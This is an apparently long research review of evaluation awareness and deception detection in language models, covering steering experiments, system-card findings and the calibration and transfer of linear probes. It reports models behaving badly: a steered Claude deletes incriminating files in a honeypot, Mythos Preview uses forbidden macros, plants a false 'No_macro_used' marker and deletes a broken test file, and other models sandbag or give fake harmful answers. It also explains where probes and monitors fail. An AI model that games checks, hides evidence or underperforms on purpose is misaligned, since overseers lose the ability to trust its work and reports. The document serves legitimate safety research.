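At a strength of −0.8, the random direction lowered AUROC almost as much as the evaluation direction did, although Nayan and colleagues say that random vectors reproduced none of the effects. Because any disturbance can make a model worse at telling two kinds of transcript apart, the share of transcripts that the model labels as tests is more informative. The evaluation direction lowered this share at the negative strength and raised it at the positive one, as expected. But the random direction also changed the share for real conversations, by 10 to 12 points compared with 16 to 21 for the evaluation direction. There is only one random result at each strength, so it is hard to say how unusual the evaluation direction is.

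The effect on safety is better supported. Steering towards evaluation raised the success rate of 200 HarmBench attacks by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards deployment lowered it by the same amount. Steering along the random direction at +0.8 lowered it by 2.5 points. The model kept most of its general ability at +0.8, with accuracy falling from 84.8 to 81.8 percent on GSM8K and from 61.4 to 60.2 percent on MMLU.

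Abdelnabi and Salem also found that steering towards awareness made models comply more. Yet when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell. The vector may therefore represent something other than the presence of a grader, such as the idea that a request is unreal. Telling Qwen2-7B that a situation was hypothetical raised its compliance by 30.1 points. This explanation is tentative because the prompt results come from many models and the steering result from only one.

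On the third task, which used the SAD prompts, the reported score conflicts with the explanation given for it. Nayan and colleagues write that steering raised "discrimination" from −0.05 to +0.945 because the model labelled every deployment prompt as evaluation. On the Needham transcripts, they define discrimination as the share of tests labelled as tests minus the share of real conversations labelled as tests. By that definition, a model that labels every deployment prompt as evaluation cannot score above 0, so the figure may instead describe a bias towards the answer "evaluation". The random direction produced −0.235, so it had some effect on this task too.

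Nayan and colleagues also present steering results for QwQ-32B, but they credit these to Abdelnabi and Salem, so the results are not a replication. They report that the model verbalised awareness in 17.8 percent of answers without steering, 58.0 percent after steering towards awareness and 0.8 percent after steering away from it. Abdelnabi and Salem's own values are 17.7, 57.9 and 0.81 percent. Nayan and colleagues describe this experiment and their own as using the same direction, although Abdelnabi and Salem derived theirs from passages of reasoning and applied it by editing weights.

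## What have developers found inside their frontier models?

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which only the developer has for most frontier models. Much of the evidence on these models therefore comes from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include interpretability tests, and later cards repeat its main experiment. In this experiment, researchers find directions related to being tested, subtract them while the model works through an alignment test, and count how often it misbehaves. If the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, it should misbehave more often once the directions are subtracted.

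### What changed during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training

Anthropic first compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and looked for the features whose average strength had grown most on several sets of prompts.

Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most on the alignment tests. One of them, labelled "fake or suspicious content", activates on false statements and made-up terms, and it makes words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely in the output. It increased more than any other feature on the synthetic honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic measured the features on the honeypot prompts without the model's responses, so the increase was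 not a reaction to the model's own remarks about being tested. Features barely changed on ordinary documents.

A feature for fake content might activate on any story about an invented company, so it does not necessarily represent tests. Anthropic also notes that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios used in training. The model may have learned to recognise that particular style, in which case the increase would be weaker evidence about other tests. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Sonnet 4.5 to identify evaluations, the model did not do especially well compared with earlier models. Anthropic infers that the model could already recognise tests early in post-training, and that further training made this recognition more prominent.

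The company also exaggerated the difference between two models' outputs, using logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities:

amplified logits = new model's logits + α · (new model's logits − old model's logits)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and α = −1 gives the old one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model and α = 1, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned more often and earlier in its answers that it was being tested, including in a scenario where it had not done so before. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that the model had represented the test internally without mentioning it.

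The hint is weak because amplification can turn a slight tendency into a likely output. Suppose Sonnet 4 would call a scenario a test 1 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 would do so 10 percent of the time. If we treat this as a yes-or-no choice, amplification with α = 1 raises the probability to 55 percent. The amplified model would then usually mention a test in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 rarely does, and this would not show that Sonnet 4.5 had recognised the scenario as a test.

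### The honeypot experiment

Anthropic chose 14 vectors to test whether these representations affect behaviour. Four were the features that had grown during training, and six were other features related to fiction, simulations and tests, found through less systematic searches. The last four were differences in final-token activations between contrastive prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

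The researchers then subtracted each vector at every token while the model responded to 100 honeypot prompts. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect without making the output incoherent, and excluded garbled answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones.

| Model and steering | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions |
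|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unsteered | over 80% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, 14 evaluation-related vectors | fewer with every vector | 0% to 8–9%, mostly 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, 10 random features | smaller reductions | 0% |
| Sonnet 4, unsteered | fewer than Sonnet 4.5 | about 11% |

In one scenario, the model is an assistant that has been sharing a company's confidential techniques with students. It learns that a compliance scan may expose this, and that a maintenance window will let it delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete evidence and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the vector that contrasts an AI undergoing testing with an AI in conversation, the model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unverbalised awareness of being tested contributed to the original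 refusal.

The steered model also did not reason about the deletion, whereas unsteered Claude models usually do reason about their misbehavior in these scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning. Steering with random features produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 runs, while the best vectors produced 8 or 9 in 100, which is evidence against the impaired reasoning explanation. Smaller effects are harder to interpret, because a rate of 1 percent is only one run in 100.

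The random features used as a control had the same length as the ten chosen features, but the four contrastive vectors varied in length and had no matched control. Each contrastive vector also came from only one pair of prompts, and Noël found in open-weight models that the wording of a pair can account for most of the resulting direction.

Subtracting a vector could also have side effects, such as weakening a representation of ethical conduct. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrastive prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the features do not seem to concern ethics. These facts do not rule it out, since a direction can overlap with refusal even when the prompts used to derive it never mention refusing, and the feature that promotes the word "fraud" is obviously related to wrongdoing.

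The effect of steering varied between tests. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in all 50 research-sabotage scenarios and never misbehaved. Steering raised its rate of misaligned actions to a few percent, compared with more than 40 percent for unsteered Sonnet 4. In tests of financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10 percent of answers and never misbehaved with or without steering, so its good conduct there evidently did not depend on these directions.

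Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. Steering both models would make the comparison fairer, because Sonnet 4 may also behave better when it recognises a test. Steering Sonnet 4 could raise its 11 percent rate of misbehaviour and make the improvement look larger.

An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same steering and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes this as evidence that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways unrelated to awareness. However, almost every steering vector removed all mentions of a test from the early snapshot. If the final model had more ways to recognise a test, subtracting one direction would remove less of its awareness, and its behaviour could worsen less for that reason alone.

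### Do these features matter without steering?

Anthropic also checked whether natural variation in the four features that had grown during training predicted the model's behavior. It used the early snapshot because the final model gave too few answers that didn't mention tests. It sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypot prompts, for a total of 1,000.

The features were modestly better than chance at separating answers that mentioned a test from those that did not. Among answers that did not, they weakly predicted whether the model misbehaved. Both results were weaker when the researchers used only the prompt, where the model's own words could not affect the features. The features therefore explain at most a small part of the difference between runs.

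Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap in open-weight models, where steering affected mentions of evaluation more clearly than the probe predicted them. But we should also expect weak prediction if the features are strong on nearly all honeypots, because there would be little variation to relate to behaviour. A set of prompts that mixed honeypots with realistic opportunities to misbehave would better test how much the features matter.

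### A weaker effect in Claude Opus 4.5

After Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 without any prompts resembling honeypots. An early snapshot mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training until the two models were similar. Anthropic suspects the rise came partly from teaching the model to think about why a user might be asking something, since a provocative request may be a test.

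This time, one vector was an average over many contrastive system prompts from Hua and colleagues' study, so it should depend less on the wording of any single pair. Others reused the contrasts between testing and conversation and between fiction and reality. Anthropic also selected autoencoder features that separated transcripts in which a model recognised an evaluation from those in which it did not. The researchers took all the vectors from the middle layer and subtracted them at 0.25 times the average length of an activation there, which was about the strongest steering that did not produce strange output.

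Most of the effects were small, and some were no larger than those of random features.

| Test | Effect of subtracting evaluation vectors | Effect of random features |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audits | modest rise in misaligned behaviour | similar but weaker |
| Research sabotage, framing for crimes | no change | – |
| Blackmail | slight rise with some vectors | no rise |
| Deceiving users on a developer's orders | worse with several vectors, better with some | sometimes as large |
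| Sycophancy | worse with several vectors, better with some | sometimes as large |
| Biology questions | no significant change | – |

In the automated audits, another model plays the user and sets up situations that might lead the target model to misbehave. Steering produced no new kinds of extreme behaviour in these audits, but it made the mildly worrying behaviour that already occurred somewhat more common. Anthropic concludes that some of the increase, though probably not all, came from pushing the activations into an unusual range.

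The biology questions tested whether Opus 4.5 was sandbagging. If it were hiding dangerous knowledge because it recognised a capability test, subtracting its representation of evaluation awareness might have raised its score. Neither that nor subtracting a refusal vector had a significant effect. This is some evidence that the model was not underperforming on purpose, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging, because Nguyen and colleagues' probe directions also failed to restore accuracy in a model explicitly told to sandbag.

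Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness was less salient to Opus 4.5 than to Sonnet 4.5, but cautions that the vectors and tests differed between the two models. Both models mentioned being tested at similar rates. If the inference is right, how often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably indicate how much its behaviour depends on evaluation awareness.

### Estimating unverbalised awareness

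Verbalised and internal measures of evaluation awareness diverged for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that the model mentioned evaluations less often than Opus 4.5 but could often distinguish them from real use without saying so. To estimate how common this is, developers need a way to detect awareness that the model doesn't express in its output.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview estimates how often the model shows evaluation awareness without verbalising it. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, on the last token before each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its upcoming response. Researchers then graded the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness, such as a remark that the conversation appeared to be a simulated safety test. A turn counts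 as unverbalised awareness if the description contains such a sign but the model's reasoning and answer do not.

The transcripts came from automated audits. Anthropic first removed those whose scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring, so that the verbaliser would not just repeat the prompt. The result depends heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Turns with any evaluation awareness | 7.6% |
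| Turns with ambiguous signs | 9.4% |
| Separate conversations with unverbalised awareness | 28.7% |
| Full audits with some latent awareness | more than half |
| Turns in internal coding sessions with latent awareness | about 0.3% |

A full audit can contain several conversations that the target model sees as separate. Anthropic reports that 71.3 percent of these conversations show no unverbalised awareness, which leaves 28.7 percent. This is probably the source of the figure of about 29 percent of transcripts given by hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*. It does not mean that the model suspected a test for 29 percent of the time, since one turn is enough to count a conversation. If 6.5 percent of turns show unverbalised awareness and turns are independent, a conversation of five turns has a 28.5 percent chance of containing at least one:

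1 − (1 − 0.065)⁵ = 0.285

The figure for full audits is even higher, partly because some audits end with a debriefing in which the auditor talks openly about the test.

The coding sessions are a control for false alarms. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested evaluation awareness in only seven of 465 transcripts of Anthropic employees' real work, which contained about 2,700 turns in total. The tool therefore probably doesn't report evaluation awareness regardless of context. But most coding sessions don't resemble an audit, and Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more frequent in real situations with higher stakes.

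The estimate could also be too low. In hugobowne's breakdown of the 7.6 percent, 6.5 percent of turns had only unverbalised awareness, 0.8 percent had only verbalised awareness and 0.3 percent had both. The verbaliser therefore detected awareness in only about a quarter of the 1.1 percent of turns in which the model mentioned a test. In some of the missed cases, awareness may have arisen only while the model was writing, after the token that the verbaliser reads. Others may be failures of the tool, which could miss unverbalised awareness just as often.

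Anthropic also built a linear probe, using a difference-in-means direction from synthetic prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. The probe's scores were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's results. The card illustrates unverbalised awareness with four transcripts that both methods flagged, each with a probe score in the top 5 percent. In one, a user of a fictional darknet market asks the model to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refuses because of the danger of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's output describes a safety evaluation with an increasingly manipulative user.

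Agreement between the two methods makes these four cases more convincing, but the weak overall correlation counts against the idea that one direction captures evaluation awareness. Either the direction misses much of what the verbaliser detects, or the verbaliser often describes something other than evaluation awareness. The verbaliser can also add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. For example, a person who reads a request for uranium in a chat would suspect a test, and a verbaliser might likewise describe a test when the activation represents only the request.

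Anthropic found no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that provoked the most unverbalised evaluation awareness and the others. Awareness may still have had an effect, because those scenarios also involved unusual temptations, such as a threatened shutdown, which could have worsened the model's behaviour and offset any improvement from awareness.

The same tool found signs that the model was thinking about graders during training. In one task, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of automated script. It used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The verbaliser described the variable as a signal to potential checkers and a way to evade detection, though the model had not written this. In another task, the model was told not to modify any test files, but it deleted one that its changes had broken. The verbaliser's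 descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10 percent of the tokens.

These cases come closer to strategic deception than a suspicion of being tested does, because the false marker had an apparent purpose. In the second case, Anthropic found no autoencoder feature for grader awareness. It trusts the verbaliser anyway, because the descriptions mentioned the grader so often, and suspects that its autoencoders were too small to have learned such a feature. Anthropic did not test whether thinking about a grader caused the model's behaviour, so the evidence suggests that grader awareness can be decoded from the model, but not that the model acted on it.

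### Two explanations for cooperation with misuse

Anthropic also steered an early version of Mythos Preview, using the same general method as the Opus 4.6 card. An automated process generated matched prompts for three contrasts: whether an agent recognises a test, whether people monitor outputs, and whether an agent behaves differently when observed. The controls came from contrastive pairs on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving or leaving, which made them stricter than random features.

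The steering acted on all layers at once, at a strength of 0.1, where 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Vectors added at successive layers can accumulate in the residual stream, so this steering was not necessarily weaker than the steering at 0.25 used on Opus 4.5.

Subtracting each of the three vectors reduced mentions of evaluation and moderately increased average misaligned behaviour in the audits. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Cooperation with human misuse rose most. Cooperation with harmful system prompts and deception of users rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Some of the evaluation vectors had only modest or non-significant effects on particular behaviours, as did the random vectors. Anthropic says these results are in line with those from earlier models.

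One explanation for the rise in misuse in both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is that steering makes the models respond to harmful requests as they would in real use, where they are less cautious. Anthropic proposed a similar mechanism for Sonnet 4.5, in which recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. The model would then be more careful in tests without intending to fool the evaluators, but safety tests would still underestimate how often it helps with misuse after release.

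The other explanation is that steering removes a suspicion that the model also needs for recognising misuse. In both a staged test and a request made under a false pretext, the situation is not what it seems. If the model represents both with some of the same directions, subtracting those directions would make it easier to deceive than it ever is in real use.

Several findings make this second explanation plausible. In Sonnet 4.5, the feature for "fake or suspicious content" was one of the two vectors with the broadest effects in audits. Learning to examine users' motives may have also led Opus 4.5 to consider whether it was being tested. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a feature for "unsafe and risky code" seemed to represent both a forbidden action and its negative connotation. Moderately strengthening this feature led the model to refuse the task, so a direction named after its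 content can also represent part of the model's reaction to that content.

The pattern of misbehaviour has more than one possible explanation. Steering had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation in Mythos Preview, and in Sonnet 4.5 it mainly produced passive compliance with harmful instructions. A model would behave this way if steering had merely made it more gullible, or if it had no hidden aims but was a little less careful when it thought no one was testing it. The results are therefore evidence against the hypothesis that the models suppress hidden aims only while they detect a test, though steering might have left them aware enough to keep suppressing those aims.

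The strength of steering is another reason not to treat the steered rates as estimates of real behaviour. Suppose tests score 4 on average along an evaluation direction and real conversations score 1. Subtracting 3 would make a test resemble real use, while subtracting 6 would give −2, a score that might never occur in practice. Anthropic chose the strength based on how much steering it could apply before the model's output deteriorated, and that amount need not match the difference between tests and real use.

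A more informative experiment would apply the same steering to real attempts at misuse that the model did not take for tests. Steering should change little if the first explanation is right, because there is little test awareness to remove, but cooperation should rise there too if the second is right. Researchers could also ask the steered model to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. If it did this worse than before, part of the rise in cooperation during the audits would come from poorer judgement about misuse.

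Steering evaluation awareness can have opposite effects in different models. In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiments, the open-weight model QwQ-32B complied with more harmful tasks when they steered it towards awareness, whereas the Claude models did so when Anthropic steered them away from it. This may be because the models learned to respond to tests differently. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on honeypots in which good conduct was the right answer, while a model trained mostly on problems to solve might treat a test as a reason to complete the task.

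### Later models and outside evidence

Mentions of evaluation have not followed a steady trend in Anthropic's later models. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model mentioned evaluations more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's measurements. Petri, an open-source set of automated audits, gave the opposite result, which Anthropic thought was wrong. Anthropic reports significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8, showed significant awareness of evaluations and significant reasoning about being graded, and did not always verbalise them.

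Evaluation awareness has also limited which tests a developer can use. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withholds full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model often said that these were tests. Because the scenarios were variants of three stories, Anthropic expected that the model was often aware of being tested in the remaining answers too, without saying so.

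All the steering rates, feature comparisons and verbaliser estimates for Claude models come from Anthropic itself. Outside researchers cannot repeat these measurements without access to the models' activations and, for some results, to Anthropic's autoencoders and verbaliser. Outside testers can check only the models' outputs, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it measured how often Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned or identified evaluations.

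Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an anti-scheming study that removed evaluation-aware passages from a model's reasoning, and covert behaviour then increased. Anthropic's results show a change in the same direction. However, the anti-scheming study tests only verbalised awareness. Donnelly and colleagues also cite later work by Knecht and others in which the same kind of editing had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

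*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* comes closest to an outside replication of the steering. In its experiment on Kimi-K2.5, only Anthropic's contrast between fiction and reality transferred. In Sonnet 4.5, this contrast and the feature for fake content were the two vectors that increased several kinds of misbehaviour in the audits. Since the same contrast works in two developers' models, there is some evidence that the models share a representation, but it may represent whether events are real, with tests as one kind of unreal event.

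## How well do linear probes detect strategic deception?

Researchers can produce thousands of examples of a model lying on request, but they have very few of a capable model misleading someone to reach its own goal. They therefore usually train deception probes on instructed examples and test them on scenarios in which the model has a reason to mislead. A probe is useful only if it transfers from the instructed examples to these scenarios.

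### Building and calibrating a deception probe

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the recipe in detail. Researchers insert each of about 200 short statements of fact as the model's own response, once after a system prompt telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They discard the last five tokens, so a response may end at "The blue whale is the", before it has become true or false. They then train a logistic regression on one layer's activations to predict which system prompt preceded the response. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over its tokens.

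The response is identical in both versions, so the probe can use only the difference that the system prompt made to the activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, and later papers report that their probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a test.

A monitor needs a threshold for flagging responses, so many studies choose one that flags 1 percent of ordinary responses and report the probe's recall, the share of deceptive responses it flags. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the original method in *Did you lie?* and found that the released code set this threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

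The corrected threshold must have been higher, which is surprising because individual token scores usually vary more than averages do. This is possibly because some short responses had high averages. Short responses contribute few tokens when all tokens are pooled, but each counts as much as a long response when every response has a single score.

### Why 1 percent of false positives can be too many

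Suppose that 10 of 10,000 responses are deceptive, and that a probe has 80 percent recall with 1 percent false positives. It flags 8 of the 10 deceptive responses and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones. Of roughly 108 flags, only 8 are right, or 7.4 percent. In general, if a share π of all responses is deceptive, then

share of flags that are right = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

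Raising recall from 80 to 100 percent would add only two correct flags. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08 percent for half the flags to be correct at 80 percent recall.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall at such thresholds. If the scores of honest and deceptive responses both followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.98 would mean 72 percent recall at 1 percent false positives, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean only 30 percent. False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks every step of an agent's long task. If each of 50 steps had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 40 percent of honest runs would trigger at least one.

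A developer could still use such a probe as a first filter that takes little compute. Suppose a language model reviews the 108 flagged responses, confirms 90 percent of the deceptive ones and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the honest ones. About 12 flags remain, 7 of them correct. This works only if the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes. Parrack and others, cited by Natarajan and colleagues, found that these probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. The language model could correctly classify many of those cases as harmless.

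### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

Natarajan and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets of the model's own responses. They also wrote 23 pairs of system prompts for more specific behaviours, such as concealment or dishonesty under pressure. For each dataset, the table shows the AUROC of the default pair and of the best specific pair.

| Dataset | Default pair | Best specific pair |
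|---|---|---|
| Convincing game (explicit instruction to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The default probe works best where the test most resembles its training data. On MASK's known facts, it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the probe's direction would raise its AUROC on those facts to 0.626 but lower its AUROC on the convincing game to 0.016.

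Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on 80 percent of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so almost every dataset has a direction that separates its lies from its honest answers. Some of these directions may reflect wording or format, as happened with evaluation awareness. The standard recipe doesn't find a single direction that works for all ten datasets.

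The last column overstates what a developer could achieve, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair using the same data on which they report its score. When they chose a single pair using separate samples, it averaged 0.721. They recommend matching the probe to a known threat, which requires knowing in advance what kind of deception to expect. The choice of system prompts explained about 71 percent of the variation between probes in both Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of layer explained less than 6 percent. Noël found that directions for evaluation awareness similarly depend on wording.

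Other transfer results are mixed. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe on a one-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.999 within one dataset and 0.442 on another. *Rift* (2026) reports better transfer for probes trained on one model family and one way of eliciting lies, either role-play or a bluffing game. These probes detected lies of the other kind in a different family with a mean AUROC of 0.821. Response length may account for part of this performance, since the results of controlling for it varied across model families. Both the role-play and the bluffing game also set up the deception in the prompt.

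Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and others, covers six scenarios with both prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that probes were near chance in many of its settings. They also found problems with the labels in the setting where models answer hazardous-knowledge questions from WMDP under pressure. A language model without safety refusals disagreed with the marked correct answer in 34 percent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest. If every disagreement reflected a wrong label, even a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 77 percent. Label errors may therefore explain some of the poor scores on the benchmark.

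Lie detectors made by fine-tuning a whole model can also fail to transfer. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to classify whether a response was a lie. To label the data, they asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the results and changed about a quarter of the labels. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included, but the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 without this training when asked to identify lies.

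### Fake answers to harmful requests

A model may also mislead a user when its developer would want it to refuse. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied answers that look dangerous but don't work. In one example, QwQ-32B explained how to synthesise two chemicals that don't exist. Such answers fooled every output-based judge in the study. When the researchers explicitly let models choose between refusing, complying and faking an answer, many chose to fake it. However, most of the probe experiments used a system prompt that instructed the model to fake its answers.

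The probes were trained on facts paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested on EvilMath, a set of school mathematics problems rewritten around harmful subjects. An incorrect answer counted as deceptive if the model could solve a harmless version of the same problem. For comparison, GPT-5 used the model's written reasoning and answer to judge whether the model was being deceptive. The table shows F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. A perfect monitor scores 100.

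| Model | Probe | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 26.9 | 16.7 |
| Nemotron-14B | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 |

The two monitors do about equally well, and both mostly fail on small models. Those models may make more mistakes when a problem has a strange subject. The labels would then count honest mistakes as deception, and no monitor could detect them. Panfilov and colleagues also report the probe's best layer, which gives it an advantage.

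The scores may be similar because the probe is detecting a stated plan to deceive, which a text monitor can detect just as easily. The larger models often wrote in their reasoning that they intended to deceive, and the probe's score is an average that includes the reasoning tokens. In models whose written reasoning was unfaithful, the probes gave no meaningful signal.

The probes might also be detecting that the model is following an instruction to deceive. Panfilov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning QwQ-32B to answer harmful mathematics problems incorrectly without any instruction, and the probes could still separate its deceptive answers from its honest ones. The researchers also steered the original QwQ-32B along the probe's direction, which lowered the share of deliberate wrong answers to 5 percent or raised it to 96 percent. Part of the increase could be errors from a model damaged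 by steering. Damage would not explain the decrease, so the decrease is better evidence that the model uses something along this direction.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also work on lies that a model learned in training. Their prompted test, Varied Deception, uses trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answers them under one of 64 honest or 64 lie-inducing system prompts. The lie-inducing prompts include pressure, role-play and direct instructions, and half also tell the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

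For the trained lies, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For example, one kind underperforms on mathematics questions in English, and another believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only answers in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

They compared four detectors. The first was the standard probe. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it has just lied. The third classifies the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth uses GPT-5.5 Pro to judge the model's written reasoning and response. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest responses that a detector leaves unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows median results on the same underlying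 models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The GPT-5.5 Pro judge reached 0.82 on the trained lies. Cooney and colleagues caution that their method favours the judge, because they selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

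The standard probe's AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, but its balanced accuracy of 0.52 is not. Part of the failure therefore comes from the threshold, which was set using ordinary Alpaca responses. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 1 percent, this balanced accuracy would correspond to a recall of only 5 percent. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68.

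Training wasn't the only cause of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide its belief about the user's gender, the standard probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.5, so it evidently doesn't generalise to this kind of lie, whether prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably does explain its decline.

Across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on prompted lies from more capable models. How probes compare with text monitors depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning. On Qwen 3.5 27B, the text judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.97 and the standard probe 0.95. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't produce separate reasoning, the judge was near chance at 0.53 while the probe reached 0.84. An incorrect trivia answer looks the same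 whether it is a lie or a mistake, so in this case the activations contain information that the text does not.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Probe scores were strongly elevated on a sandbagging model called Cedar across many evaluations, but in noughts and crosses they were higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. Another model, Oak, sandbagged unless given a password, and its probe scores were no higher without the password than with it. The second team considered probes arguably its most successful method in that phase of the game, but did not trust them enough to act on them confidently. Cooney and colleagues point out that these models may have had no concept of themselves as sandbagging, in which case a probe for lying had nothing to detect.

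A probe may also stop working after training that isn't aimed at evading it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and others in which reinforcement learning never used the probe's score, yet mean AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of data fell to 0.376 across four models (standard deviation 0.261). The information the probe used may still be present after such training. In the paper's own experiments with a model that learned to answer falsely for a reward, probes trained only on compliant answers had an AUROC near zero, meaning they separated the two classes almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive answers reached 1.000.

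### Agents in games and software environments

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game *Among Us*. Two impostors try to eliminate five crewmates without being found out, and the players discuss their suspicions before voting to remove someone. The instructions explain the rules without giving examples of how to lie, and the models devise their own deceptions. A probe on Phi-4, trained on separate honest and dishonest examples, reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. GPT-4o-mini labeled the lying and deception by rating each step of the game.

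These scores are less informative than they look because the deception label was closely correlated with being an impostor. The model's prompt states its role, so a probe that detected the role would score nearly as well without distinguishing an impostor's lies from its truthful remarks. A better test would compare the probe's scores on lies and truthful remarks from the same player. The game is also close to role-play, since everyone expects some players to lie.

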